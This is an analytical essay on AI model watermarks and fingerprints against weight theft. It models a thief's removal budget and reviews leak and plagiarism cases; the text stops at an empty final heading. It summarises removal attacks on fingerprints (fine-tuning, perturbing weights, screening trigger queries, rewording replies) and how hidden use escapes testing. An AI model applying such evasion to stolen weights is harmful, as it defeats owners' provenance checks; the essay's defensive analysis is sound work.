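# Open-weight and distilled models as the baseline for what a model thief will pay to remove a watermark

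## Watermarks, stolen weights and the retraining standard

Model watermarking lets the developer of an AI model recognise a copy taken without permission. The developer hides a signal, the watermark, in the model and keeps the method of detecting it secret. A thief who suspects a watermark will try to remove it before using the copy, so the watermark is of little use unless removing it is expensive. Researchers usually judge that expense against the cost of training a similar model from scratch.

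In that comparison, the thief's only other way to obtain such a model is to train one. But the thief can now do so more cheaply by downloading an open-weight model (one published for anyone to run) or by training a model on another model's outputs (distillation). If either comes close enough to the stolen model, the thief has much less reason to pay to remove the watermark, so a watermark could deter theft even if it were much weaker than the usual standard requires.

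### What a thief takes

A neural network turns its input into an output using a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, explains why they are an attractive target. Reproducing the weights requires the data, algorithms and computing power used to train them, and the report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has copied the weights needs only the architecture (the layout of the network, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

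In return, the thief can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. In a January 2024 leak, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model that an employee of a business partner with early access had leaked (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025, *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*).

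Theft in this sense concerns closed models, which others can query but whose weights the developer keeps. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has released it to the public. Watermarks are also used on open-weight models to catch people who break the licence, but those people, unlike thieves, got the weights legally.

### How the owner tests a suspect model

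An owner who can get the suspect model's weights can test for a watermark by comparing numbers. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple scheme for this. The last layer of a language model has one adjustable number, a bias, for each of the n tokens in its vocabulary, and raising a token's bias makes the model slightly more likely to write that token. The owner draws n random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ε², adds one to each bias, and keeps the list, Δ, as a secret key.

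To test a suspect model, the owner subtracts the original biases from the suspect's, multiplies each difference by the matching entry of Δ, and adds up the products. For an untouched copy, the differences are Δ itself, so the total is close to nε². For a model with no connection to the key, positive and negative products roughly cancel, leaving a total near zero. The owner sets a threshold between the two. Christ and colleagues prove, under assumptions about what the thief knows, that a thief can escape this test only by making a change to the biases nearly √n times as large as the owner's.

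Usually, though, the owner can't inspect the suspect model's weights. The thief runs the copy on private machines, so the owner, like any member of the public, can only send it questions and read its answers. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the common test for this situation. Before any theft, the owner trains the model to give a fixed answer y to a trigger prompt x. Later, the owner sends x to the suspect model and checks whether the reply begins with y.

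The question and answer must be a pair that no other model would produce, so "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris" would be useless. *EditMF* (2025) uses invented facts about a non-existent author, a novel and its protagonist, according to Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (LLM stands for large language model). Suppose the owner makes up a novelist called Ilse Varnholt, a novel called *The Salt Ledger* and a heroine called Oda Brandt, and edits the weights so that the model links the three. When the owner asks the suspect model, "Who is the protagonist in Ilse Varnholt's *The Salt Ledger*?", a copy will reply "Oda Brandt", while an unrelated model could produce that name only by luck.

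Owners plant more than one such pair; Nasery and colleagues used sets of 16 and 128. There is no agreement on what counts as a match. The strictest rule requires the reply to open with the exact answer, which makes a false accusation unlikely but lets a thief escape by forcing a different first word. The loosest rule accepts a keyword anywhere in the reply.

The two tests can work in sequence. In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023), the owner first gathers evidence through queries and then obtains the weights through law enforcement. A thief who gets past the queries may never face the second test.

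### Marks on models and marks on text

Much of the public discussion of AI watermarks is about labelling machine-written text rather than identifying stolen models. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) distinguishes text watermarking, which detects whether a passage came from a particular model, from model fingerprinting, which verifies whether a suspect model derives from a protected one.

A common way to watermark text is to alter sampling, the step in which the serving software picks the next token from the network's probabilities. The software favours tokens on a secret list, and a detector later counts how many of them appear. This watermark is not in the weights, so, as Christ and colleagues point out, someone who has the model and its code can rewrite the sampling step and recover the original model with no loss of quality. Removing it takes a weight thief almost no effort, but that is not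 evidence about how easily marks in the weights can be removed.

Some methods do both jobs. The owner can detect Christ and colleagues' watermark either in the model's weights or in about 300 tokens of its text. *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers* (2026) discusses fingerprints made by training a text watermark into the weights for one subject. The owner can then ask a suspect model many questions on that subject and combine the weak statistical evidence from its answers.

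Researchers use "fingerprint" and "watermark" inconsistently. In *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trigger-and-response technique called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another. They would reserve "fingerprint" for traits a model already has and "watermark" for inserted signals. Xu and colleagues use "fingerprint" for both, which is more convenient when discussing theft. In this usage, a fingerprint is any trait, natural or inserted, by which an owner can recognise a model, and an inserted fingerprint is also a watermark. The developer can choose how strong to make a fingerprint only if it is inserted.

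### The retraining standard

Removing a watermark means changing a stolen model, or how the thief serves it, so that the owner's test fails but the model stays useful. A thief might fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or use a filter to block suspicious queries. The definition requires the model to stay useful because anyone can erase a watermark by wrecking the model.

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, an early formal treatment of model watermarking, noted a second trivial way to escape a watermark, which is to ignore the marked model and train a new one. No watermark can prevent this, so their definition of a persistent mark limits the adversary's time. If a procedure takes the marked model and, in time t, produces an accurate model without the mark, then the same procedure must also produce an accurate model in time t when started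 from any other model, including an untrained one. Removing a persistent mark therefore takes at least as long as training from scratch, so starting from the stolen weights saves no time.

Under the simplest form of the retraining standard, a watermark is strong enough if removing it costs at least as much as training a comparable model.

Later work used retraining as the standard for judging removal attacks. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which surveys and tests watermarks on image classifiers, calls a removal attack efficient if the resources it needs are "small compared to retraining a model from scratch". It rates an attack as fast if it takes less than 25% of the time needed to train an unmarked model, medium between 25% and 75%, and slow beyond that. Yan and colleagues use the same comparison to describe the thief's motives. The first constraint on their attacker is that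 removal "should not cost more resources than training a [deep neural network] from scratch", and they describe this attacker as "usually unwilling" to spend computing power on a similar scale. *SEW* (2026) still compares removal attacks by a budget that includes training cost.

None of this is advice to accept a watermark just because it meets the standard. Lukas and colleagues count a scheme as robust only if no attack succeeds at any speed. But it is easy to infer from such statements that, if no thief will pay more than the price of a training run, a developer gains nothing by making removal more expensive than that.

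The scale looks odd when applied to large language models. A quarter of the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 is $19.5 million, so if cost is roughly proportional to running time, a removal attack costing $19 million would count as fast.

For many of the models this literature considered, the thief's main alternative to stealing was training. One example is a classifier that a hospital supplier has trained on its own labelled scans, since nobody gives away a classifier for exactly that job. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2023) lists the usual motives for stealing a model: the thief lacks the data, expertise, time or computing power to train one, or does not want to pay the fees or accept the licence. Several papers include such limits in their threat models. The attacker in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable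 Adversarial Examples* (2019) is short of labelled data, since otherwise "there would be no need to steal a model". *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) restricts the attacker's data for the same reason.

Some image classifiers did have free equivalents. Adi and colleagues mention in their introduction that the most accurate visual system of the day was free to download, but they were concerned with models sold to customers. Lukas and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two public collections of labelled images, but stipulated that the attacker had labels for at most a third of the data. The premise that no free equivalent exists fits bespoke models well, but it was doubtful for general-purpose ones even then.

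### The alternative left out

These papers all sensibly compare stealing a model and removing its watermark with what the thief could do otherwise, but the only alternative they consider is training a model. Christ and colleagues, writing about language models, argue that no watermark can hold against someone with enough knowledge to train an unmarked model, so they restrict their proof to adversaries who are uncertain about what high-quality text looks like. But an adversary could do just as well by downloading an unmarked model of equal quality, which doesn't require that knowledge.

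Nasery and colleagues state the missing premise. They assume that the thief "cannot run a different LLM of the same quality as the fingerprinted one". Their thief holds the weights, serves the model to users over the internet, and knows the marking method but not the random choices made in applying it. They explain the assumption when they set aside an attack in which the thief uses a second language model to reword each reply before the user sees it. The attack would require a second model as good as the first, and they write that having one "defeats the purpose of stealing" the first.

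This assumption is reasonable in an experiment. Without it, the best attack on any watermark would be to serve some other model, and the experiment would reveal nothing about the ten watermarking schemes it tests. Whether the assumption holds for actual thieves is an empirical question, and it may be false for a given model in a given month. Where it is false, a thief who only wants a model of that quality has no reason to steal one, let alone pay to remove its watermark.

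The assumption also excludes only models as good as the stolen one. Nasery and colleagues let their thief use weaker models, and some of their attacks use GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to screen out suspicious queries. Many models fall between GPT-2 and the stolen one in quality. Some are open-weight models only a little worse than the best closed ones, and a thief can run them without a closed developer's restrictions or monitoring and with no watermark to remove. The stated assumptions allow the thief to have such a model, and a thief who has one gains only the difference in quality by stealing the better one. This leaves open how much that thief would still pay to remove a watermark when a nearly equal model is free.

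## Deriving the most a thief would pay for removal

A thief who already holds a marked model can run it as it is, remove the mark and then run it, or do something else. Becker's economic essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. If the thief reasons this way, they will pay for removal only if it leaves them better off than both of the other choices, which limits how much they will pay.

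### What each choice is worth

The calculation needs six quantities, all in the same units of money:

- V is the value of the stolen model to the thief, after the cost of running it.
- d is the value lost because removal damages the model.
- L is the penalty if the owner catches the thief, including fines, lost customers and the forced closure of a service.
- p is the chance that the owner catches a thief who runs the model with the mark intact.
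- q is the chance that the owner catches the thief after removal.
- c is the price of removal, including computing power, data and labour.

The chance q is rarely zero, because the removal may be incomplete and the owner may have other evidence, such as server logs or an informer. The mark therefore adds only p − q to the thief's risk.

A thief can expect V − pL by running the marked copy, or V − d − qL − c by removing the mark first. These expressions assume that a 40% chance of losing 100 is as bad as a 4% chance of losing 1,000. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity. If this is true of model thieves, a rare but enormous penalty will worry them less than pL implies.

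In research on removal, Yan and colleagues measure an attacker's budget mainly by loss of usefulness, which is d, and by training cost, access to data and knowledge of the marking method, which all affect c. Their list omits the penalty and the thief's alternatives.

A mark can protect a model through d even when c is tiny. Christ and colleagues tested their watermark on the language models OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, and the strongest attack they tried was to perturb the model's parameters. This attack needs little computing power, but to bring the detection rate down to 50% it had to reduce the quality of the text to 0 out of 100, which would leave a thief with a worthless model.

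### The best alternative

The thief's best alternative, A, is the most they could gain without the stolen model. They could use an open-weight model or a distilled model, train a new model, or do nothing. The gain from each option is its value minus its cost and expected penalty. Doing nothing yields zero, so A is never negative.

*REFIT* (2019) and other papers that limit the thief's data use a simpler version of this reasoning, as does *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020). In their version, A depends on how much training data the thief has, whereas a free model raises A even for a thief with no data.

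Economists have studied the same effect in crime generally. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) models offenders who can turn to legal activities or spend money on avoiding punishment, as a thief does by removing a watermark. It identifies conditions under which better legal alternatives reduce both crime and spending on avoidance.

American courts use next-best alternatives to decide what a patent is worth. American Maize-Products sold a food additive that infringed Grain Processing's patent. It could have avoided infringement by using a different enzyme, which would have raised its production costs by 2.3% without customers noticing. Grain Processing asked for a royalty of 28% of sales. The trial judge allowed 3%, because American Maize would have changed enzymes rather than pay more. Rader (1999) upheld the award on appeal in *Grain Processing Corporation v. American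 Maize-Products Company*.

The trial judge's later opinion in *Grain Processing Corp. v. American Maize-Products Co.* (Easterbrook, 1997) gives a simpler example. If a patented memory device costs 6 cents per megabyte to make and an older, unpatented one costs 10 cents, infringement can cost the patent holder at most 4 cents per megabyte. This limit applies even if nobody currently makes the older device, because manufacturers would return to it if the new one became too expensive.

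However, a substitute counts only if it is actually available. Rader excluded those that were "only theoretically possible", and accepted the enzyme because American Maize had the necessary materials, equipment and know-how all along. The same restriction should apply to A. Training a new model is not an alternative for a thief who can't get the data, even if someone else could do it cheaply.

### The spending limit

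Removal is better than the best alternative if V − d − qL − c is greater than A. Rearranging this gives the most the thief could pay before the alternative becomes more attractive:

c < V − d − qL − A

Removal must also be better than running the marked copy, so V − d − qL − c must be greater than V − pL. V appears on both sides and cancels:

c < (p − q)L − d

The thief will pay only if both conditions hold, so the spending limit, B, is the smaller of the two amounts:

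**B = min(V − d − qL − A, (p − q)L − d)**

The left-hand amount, the alternative term, is the value of a cleaned copy, after allowing for damage and the remaining risk, minus the value of the best alternative. The right-hand amount, the penalty term, is the reduction in expected punishment that removal brings, minus the damage it does. The penalty term doesn't depend on the model's value, so even for a very valuable model, a thief won't spend more on escaping punishment than the punishment is expected to cost.

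Each removal method has its own d and q, and therefore its own limit on what a thief would pay. The owner can influence d and q through the choice of test. When Nasery and colleagues accepted a fingerprint anywhere in a reply instead of only at the start, the simplest attack either failed more often, which raises q, or had to interfere more with the model's answers and made them worse, which raises d. In either case, a thief will pay less for that attack.

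### An example in units

Suppose V is 100, d is 3, qL is 2 and pL is 40. A cleaned copy is worth 95 before the thief pays for removal, and the marked copy is worth 60.

If the only alternative is to train an equally good model for 80, A is 100 − 80 = 20. The alternative term is then 75 and the penalty term is 35, so B is 35. If removal costs more than that, the thief will run the marked copy and accept the risk. The retraining standard would require removal to cost at least 80, which is more than twice what this thief would pay even with no free model available.

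If the thief can download a free model worth 85, A rises to 85 and B falls to 10. If the thief can also distil a model worth 93, at a cost of 4 and with an expected penalty of 1, A rises to 88 and B falls to 7.

| Best alternative | A | Alternative term | Penalty term | B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Train an equal model | 20 | 75 | 35 | 35 |
| Download a free model | 85 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Distil a model | 88 | 7 | 35 | 7 |

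B is now a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can change it a lot. If the free model is worth 80 instead of 85, B is 15 instead of 10. An error of about 6% in valuing the free model has changed the spending limit by 50%. Any estimate in dollars will be sensitive in the same way.

Free models also change the effect of harsher punishment. Suppose that L doubles, so that pL is 80 and qL is 4. If training is the only alternative, B rises from 35 to 73, because the thief has much more to lose by running the marked copy. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) found that in law enforcement generally, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught. But if the thief can download the model worth 85, doubling L reduces B from 10 to 8, because this thief would never have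 run the marked copy and the larger penalty only makes the cleaned copy riskier.

### When removal is not worth paying for

If B is negative, the thief wouldn't remove the watermark even if removal were free. Whether this is good or bad for the owner depends on which term is negative.

In the example, the alternative term becomes negative once a free model is worth more than 95. The thief will then use the free model instead of the stolen one. The free model can be worth less than the stolen model's 100 because damage and the remaining risk have reduced the value of the cleaned copy to 95.

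The penalty term is negative if removal does more damage than it saves in expected punishment. Suppose that pL is 4 instead of 40. Removal would save the thief 2 in expected punishment but do 3 in damage, so the thief will run the marked copy, which is worth 96, rather than a free model worth 85. The owner would gain nothing by making the mark harder to remove, since the thief doesn't want to remove it. A thief who runs the model privately, where the owner can't query or inspect it, is likely to be in this position.

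An owner who calculates a negative B therefore has to check whether the cause is a good free model, which makes the stolen one unattractive, or a weak threat of punishment, which makes the watermark irrelevant.

### Deciding whether to steal

B applies to a thief who already has the weights. Before the theft, the thief also has to consider K, the cost of the break-in or bribe plus the expected penalty for the theft itself. Once paid, K doesn't affect the decision whether to remove the mark. K may be close to zero for someone who downloads a model that someone else leaked, as with miqu-1-70b.

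For simplicity, assume that an unmarked copy would carry the same risk of detection, q, as a cleaned one. The mark itself deters a theft only if three conditions hold:

- V − qL − K > A: the thief would have stolen the model if it had no mark.
- V − pL − K ≤ A: stealing the model and running it with the mark intact doesn't pay.
- V − d − qL − c − K ≤ A: stealing the model and removing the mark doesn't pay either.

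Let K be 6 in the example. If training is the only alternative, A is 20, and the thief can make 54 by stealing the model and running it with its mark, so the theft pays even if nobody can remove the mark. To prevent it, the owner must first catch more thieves. If the owner increases p until pL is 74, running the marked copy no longer pays, and removal would then have to cost at least 69 to deter the theft.

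When a free model worth 85 is available, an unmarked copy is still worth stealing, since it would bring the thief 92. A marked copy would bring only 54, and a cleaned one 89 minus the cost of removal, so the mark deters the theft if removal costs at least 4. Once the thief has the weights, the 6 spent on stealing them no longer counts, and removal must cost at least 10 to discourage an attempt. If the distilled alternative worth 88 is also available, removal only has to cost 1 to deter the theft.

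If stealing the model had cost more than 13, the free model would have deterred the thief even without a watermark. So in this example, the watermark makes a difference only with thieves who can get the weights for 13 or less.

The calculation also assumes that the thief knows or suspects that the mark exists. A secret mark may help the owner catch a thief, but an owner who wants to deter theft has to let people know the mark exists. The owner usually doesn't know K, and a leak can reduce it to almost nothing, so B is a safer target for the cost of removal than the lower figure that would deter the original theft.

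### The case for the retraining standard

The retraining standard has the advantage of needing far less information. Suppose that the thief can train an equally good model at cost R with no risk of punishment. Training is then worth V − R to the thief, so A is at least that much. Substituting this bound for A shows that B is at most R − d − qL. For such a thief, the spending limit can't exceed the cost of training, regardless of the model's value, the severity of the penalty or the other models available.

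The owner can estimate R from the bill for training the original model. Estimating V and A requires guesses about the thief's customers, motives and options, and the owner may not know who the thief is. Cryptographers face a similar problem, and they usually limit an attacker's computing time and assume nothing about motives. Adi and colleagues followed this practice by including a time limit in their definition of a persistent mark, though they noted that one could limit the attacker's access to correctly labelled data instead.

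The standard also remains safe if free models disappear. The owner has to choose a mark before the theft and can't strengthen the one in a stolen copy. People can keep using open-weight models they have already downloaded, but developers could stop publishing new ones, and the free alternatives to the next closed model would be much weaker. In the example, B would return to 35 if the free and distilled models were no longer available. A mark that cost 80 to remove would still hold, but one that cost 12, which was strong enough against a thief with the free model, would fail.

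This protection doesn't hold against a thief who can't train a model. Suppose such a thief also has no useful substitute, so A is zero, and pL is 120. The alternative term is 95 and the penalty term is 115, so B is 95. This thief would pay 80 to remove the mark and still come out 15 ahead. The adversaries in *REFIT* have too little data to train a good model, so the owner's training cost may be a poor guide to what they would pay. An owner who has a unique model and faces a thief of this kind may need a stronger mark than the retraining standard requires.

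### The cost of asking for too much

For general-purpose models, the more likely mistake is to set the required removal cost too high. With the free model worth 85, the retraining standard requires a removal cost eight times the thief's limit, and the extra strength may reduce the model's quality. Lukas and colleagues measure the accuracy a model loses when its owner adds a mark, and treat the choice of settings as a contest in which owner and attacker each try to keep their own losses small. Nasery and colleagues warn that changing the weights to insert fingerprints, especially many of them, can make a model less useful. Any such loss affects every paying customer, even if no one steals the model.

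A mark that strong may also be impossible to make. Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes for marking image classifiers. None withstood every attack, and by combining attacks they could remove all the marks while keeping the models accurate. An owner who insists on the retraining standard might reject every available mark, including some that would cost an actual thief more to remove than removal was worth.

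Even if a mark did meet the standard, the owner would have trouble proving it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) poses removal as the question of whether there is a network, no larger than a given size, that agrees with the marked one on every input from normal use but answers at least one of the owner's secret test inputs differently. A program can check whether one candidate agrees with the marked network on all the normal inputs. This can show that a particular attempt failed, but not that every other attempt would. To confirm by testing that a mark meets the retraining standard, the owner would have to rule out every attack that costs less than training, including those nobody has thought of.

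A lower target can't be fully tested either, because nobody can try every attack that costs less than 10 units. But the owner can afford to give several teams 10 units each and see whether any of them removes the mark. Testing the retraining standard as thoroughly would cost about as much as training the model again for each team. The lower target is therefore easier to test and to meet, but it is safe only if the thief would accept the free model as a substitute.

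## Deciding whether a free model would satisfy the thief

Whether a thief would accept a free model depends on what they want to use the stolen model for. A company running a customer-service chatbot may hardly notice the difference between the best closed model and the best open-weight one. An intelligence agency trying to break into a well-defended network may find that only the closed model can do it.

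To estimate the spending limit, B, an owner therefore has to ask whether a free model would do the thief's job and whether the owner would ever get to test the stolen copy. B is low if a good free model makes the alternative term small, or if the owner never gets to test the copy, which makes the penalty term small.

| Thief | Would a free model do? | Could the owner test the copy? |
|---|---|---|
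| Reseller of model access | Usually, unless buyers insist on a named closed model | Yes, by buying access |
| Company building a product | Often, once adapted to the task | Usually, if the product lets the owner's questions through |
| Rival laboratory studying methods | No | No |
| Rival laboratory training from the weights | Partly | Only if it offers the resulting model to others |
| State with a secret use | Depends on the task | Almost never |
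| Leaker seeking attention | No | Yes, by downloading it |

### Resellers of model access

Resellers already sell access to models on a black market, but the known operations run on stolen accounts rather than stolen weights. Criminals steal a paying customer's login details and sell access through a proxy, a server that passes buyers' prompts to the model while the customer gets the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* reports that the security company Sysdig found criminals with stolen access to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 the day after its release in January 2025. R1 is an open-weight model that the criminals could have downloaded for free, so they were stealing the computing power to run it.

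For a reseller, A includes stolen accounts as well as free models. Stolen accounts let the reseller sell the genuine closed model at someone else's expense. Google researchers put the cost to a victim at up to $100,000 a day, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). The accounts stop working once the victim notices, and the developer can still monitor or block the prompts. Stolen weights avoid both problems, but the reseller has to pay for the computers to run them.

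Some buyers will insist on a particular closed model and refuse a free one. But a reseller who advertises a stolen model by name identifies it to its owner, so removing the watermark does less to hide the theft. Removal is worth most to a reseller who sells the model under a false name, and that reseller has to compete with everyone offering free models.

The owner can test the copy by buying access, but the service may be hard to find. Some of the proxies Sysdig studied used passwords and temporary web addresses. Even after a successful test, the owner may not know who runs the service, which makes a penalty less likely.

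### Companies building a product

A company that puts a stolen model in its product has more to lose, because it has a name and assets that a court can reach. It also has better alternatives, since it may only need a model that does one job well and can fine-tune a free model for that job. In the earlier example, a cleaned copy was worth 95 and the free model 85. Suppose the company can spend 3 on fine-tuning to make the free model worth 94 to it. A then rises from 85 to 91, and B falls from 10 to 4.

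The company could also fine-tune the stolen model, but if the task is simple, customers won't notice any further improvement. On harder tasks, a small difference in quality may be worth a lot. If the product has to find errors in long programs, for instance, customers may leave for a competitor whose model finds a few more.

An owner can easily test a chatbot, but many products add their own instructions to the customer's words and return only certain kinds of answer. A tool that sorts insurance claims won't answer a question about the heroine of *The Salt Ledger*, so the owner can't use that question as a trigger even if the trigger is still in the weights. Nasery and colleagues assume that the owner can query the thief's model, which is more realistic for resellers and general chatbots than for the insurance tool.

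### Rival laboratories

A rival laboratory may want to know how a developer made its model. It can't learn that from a free model, and it can learn only part of it, such as the architecture, from stolen weights. Much of the rest is in documents and software. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, including chip designs and details of the software that coordinates thousands of chips, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). None of that information is in a model's weights. A laboratory that steals weights to study them has no reason to remove the watermark, because it can keep them on its own machines, where the owner can't test them.

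Alternatively, the laboratory may use the weights as a starting point for its own training, and a free model can also serve that purpose. Mistral, for example, made the model that later leaked as miqu-1-70b by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had already released. A better starting model might save some training or produce a better result, so stolen weights could still have an advantage, but only to the extent that they are better than the free model. The laboratory could also copy a closed model's abilities by querying it on a large scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this.

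If the laboratory offers its new model to the public, the owner can test it for the watermark. But by then the laboratory has trained the model extensively for its own reasons, which may have erased the watermark. The price of removal, c, includes only what the thief wouldn't have spent anyway, so it could be close to zero for this thief.

### States and other secret users

A state may steal a model for one capability, such as finding weaknesses in software. General comparisons are a poor guide to whether a free model would do instead, because closed models may lead by more in hacking than in general ability. If the stolen model is worth 100 to the state and the best free one only 40, the state gains a lot from the theft, and we might expect it to give up a lot to remove the mark.

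If a state uses the stolen model in secret on a private network, the owner can't query it or inspect its weights, so the chance of detection is close to zero with or without the watermark. If removal does 3 units of damage, the penalty term is about −3. B is then negative, even though the alternative term is 57, so the state wouldn't remove the watermark even if removal were free.

Unlike the product company, the state has a low limit because nobody tests its copy. A moderately robust mark may deter the company, but no mark will deter a state that expects no test, so against the state the owner's money is better spent on making the weights harder to steal.

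Secrecy could fail if a defector published the weights or another country's spies obtained them. If the state puts the chance of this at 2% and the loss from exposure at 200 units, the mark adds 4 units to its expected losses. The state would then pay up to 1 unit for a removal that eliminated that expected loss but did 3 units of damage.

The owner may also see the model's output. If the mark also shows up in text, as Christ and colleagues' does, a state that used the stolen model to write propaganda would be publishing evidence of the theft. It could avoid this by using the model only for tasks whose results stay private.

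Private users can keep a stolen model secret too. If a trading firm runs one only for its own analysts, anyone outside the firm is unlikely to test it for a watermark unless an employee reports it.

### Leakers

Someone who leaks a model for attention gains nothing from posting one that everyone already has. The leaker may also want people to know where the model came from, in which case a watermark that identifies the developer is no threat.

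A mark that differs for each customer is more dangerous to a leaker, because it can show whose copy leaked. The leaker might lose a job or face a lawsuit, and so would have a reason to pay to remove the mark. But the leaker is probably spending their own money, and usually has no income from the model to cover the cost.

After the leak, a reseller or a company may download the model and decide whether to remove the watermark. Each will have its own spending limit, which can be much higher than the leaker's.

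### Models the developer has not released

Public comparisons of open and closed models cover only models that people outside the developer can use, but a thief inside a developer's network might take a newer one. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* reported that a misconfigured website system had exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing an unreleased model with selected customers, and claimed large improvements in reasoning, coding and cybersecurity.

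Outsiders may still be able to reach a model that is restricted to a few customers. A small group of Discord users reportedly gained access to a preview of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced it (Landymore, *Rogue Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Dangerous New Mythos AI*). Landymore describes people using the model, not copying its weights.

Suppose free models are six months behind released closed ones, and a developer finishes a model four months before releasing it. A thief who steals it the day it is finished gets a ten-month lead over the free models. In the earlier example, if the unreleased model is worth 120 instead of 100, the alternative term rises from 10 to 30, and so does B. A 20% increase in the model's value therefore triples what the thief would pay. B can't rise above 35, the value of the penalty term, even if the model is worth more.

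An attack that takes two months would use up a fifth of this thief's ten-month lead. A thief selling access to the model would also attract attention, because buyers would wonder how an unknown supplier had made something better than any public model. But a faster attack would reduce the delay, and a plausible story about the model's origin would reduce suspicion, so it would be risky for an owner to rely on either.

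An owner choosing a watermark for such a model should therefore use internal test results to compare the model with free ones. The owner also has to insert the watermark early enough. If the owner adds it in the last stage of training, earlier saved copies won't have it, and a thief who takes one has nothing to remove.

### The miqu leak

How people treat marks in practice is hard to observe, but three public episodes give some evidence. On about 28 January 2024, a leaker using the name Miqu Dev posted the model miqu-1-70b, and someone linked to it on the message board 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* quotes a post on the social network X from a few days later, in which Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said a customer's employee had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mensch said Mistral had retrained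 that model from Llama 2 to start working with its first customers. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it can run on cheaper computers.

Good free models already existed, including Mistral's own Mixtral 8x7B, which VentureBeat reported many people considered the best open model of the time. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that miqu did as well as Mixtral or better in most early tests by users. Someone who only wanted a capable model could have used Mixtral and avoided the legal risk. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic", which suggests a leaker rather than a thief trying to make money.

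The leaker, miqudev, did little to disguise the model. Some readers took its name to mean "Mistral quantized", and *miqu-1-70b / README.md* gave the prompt format as "Mistral". In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, Mensch jokingly suggested that the leaker credit Mistral, but he did not ask for the model's removal. One user there asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to escape the watermark. Another replied that the copy Mistral gave its partners was already quantised, which is consistent with Mensch's statement.

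Mensch didn't say whether the watermark had helped Mistral trace the leak, so the episode is poor evidence of how well the mark worked. But it shows that a leak can improve other people's alternatives. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wrote that miqu had quickly become one of the best open models, if not the best. Anyone willing to use a leaked model could now include it in A.

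### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. They claimed it could match leading closed models after less than $500 of training, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. Other developers soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a free model that the Chinese company ModelBest had developed with Tsinghua University and released that same month.

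On 2 June, a GitHub user pointed out that Llama3-V and ModelBest's model had the same structure and configuration file, according to Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024). They also shared a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined. China Daily reported that ModelBest then confirmed that Llama3-V, like its own model, could read the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, a collection of ancient Chinese texts. This unusual ability served as a fingerprint, although there is no sign that ModelBest planted it for that purpose.

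Pandaily's *Stanford AI Project Authors Apologize for Plagiarizing Chinese Large Model* describes only one disguise, a change to some variable names in the code. Renaming variables takes almost no effort and leaves the weights unchanged. According to Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, the students admitted that the architecture was "very similar", apologised and took the model down.

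Anyone could have built on MiniCPM openly, so hiding its origin added no capability and only made the result look more original. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) reported that the students had admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that ModelBest's chief scientist, Liu Zhiyuan, said AI's rapid development depends on sharing models and that he hoped the students would acknowledge their mistakes.

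People who want credit for making a model belong in a separate category. Their best alternative to hiding the model's origin is to publish a properly credited adaptation, so hiding it gains them a reputation for having made something new. Better free models don't reduce that gain, and may even increase it by giving them something more impressive to copy.

### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

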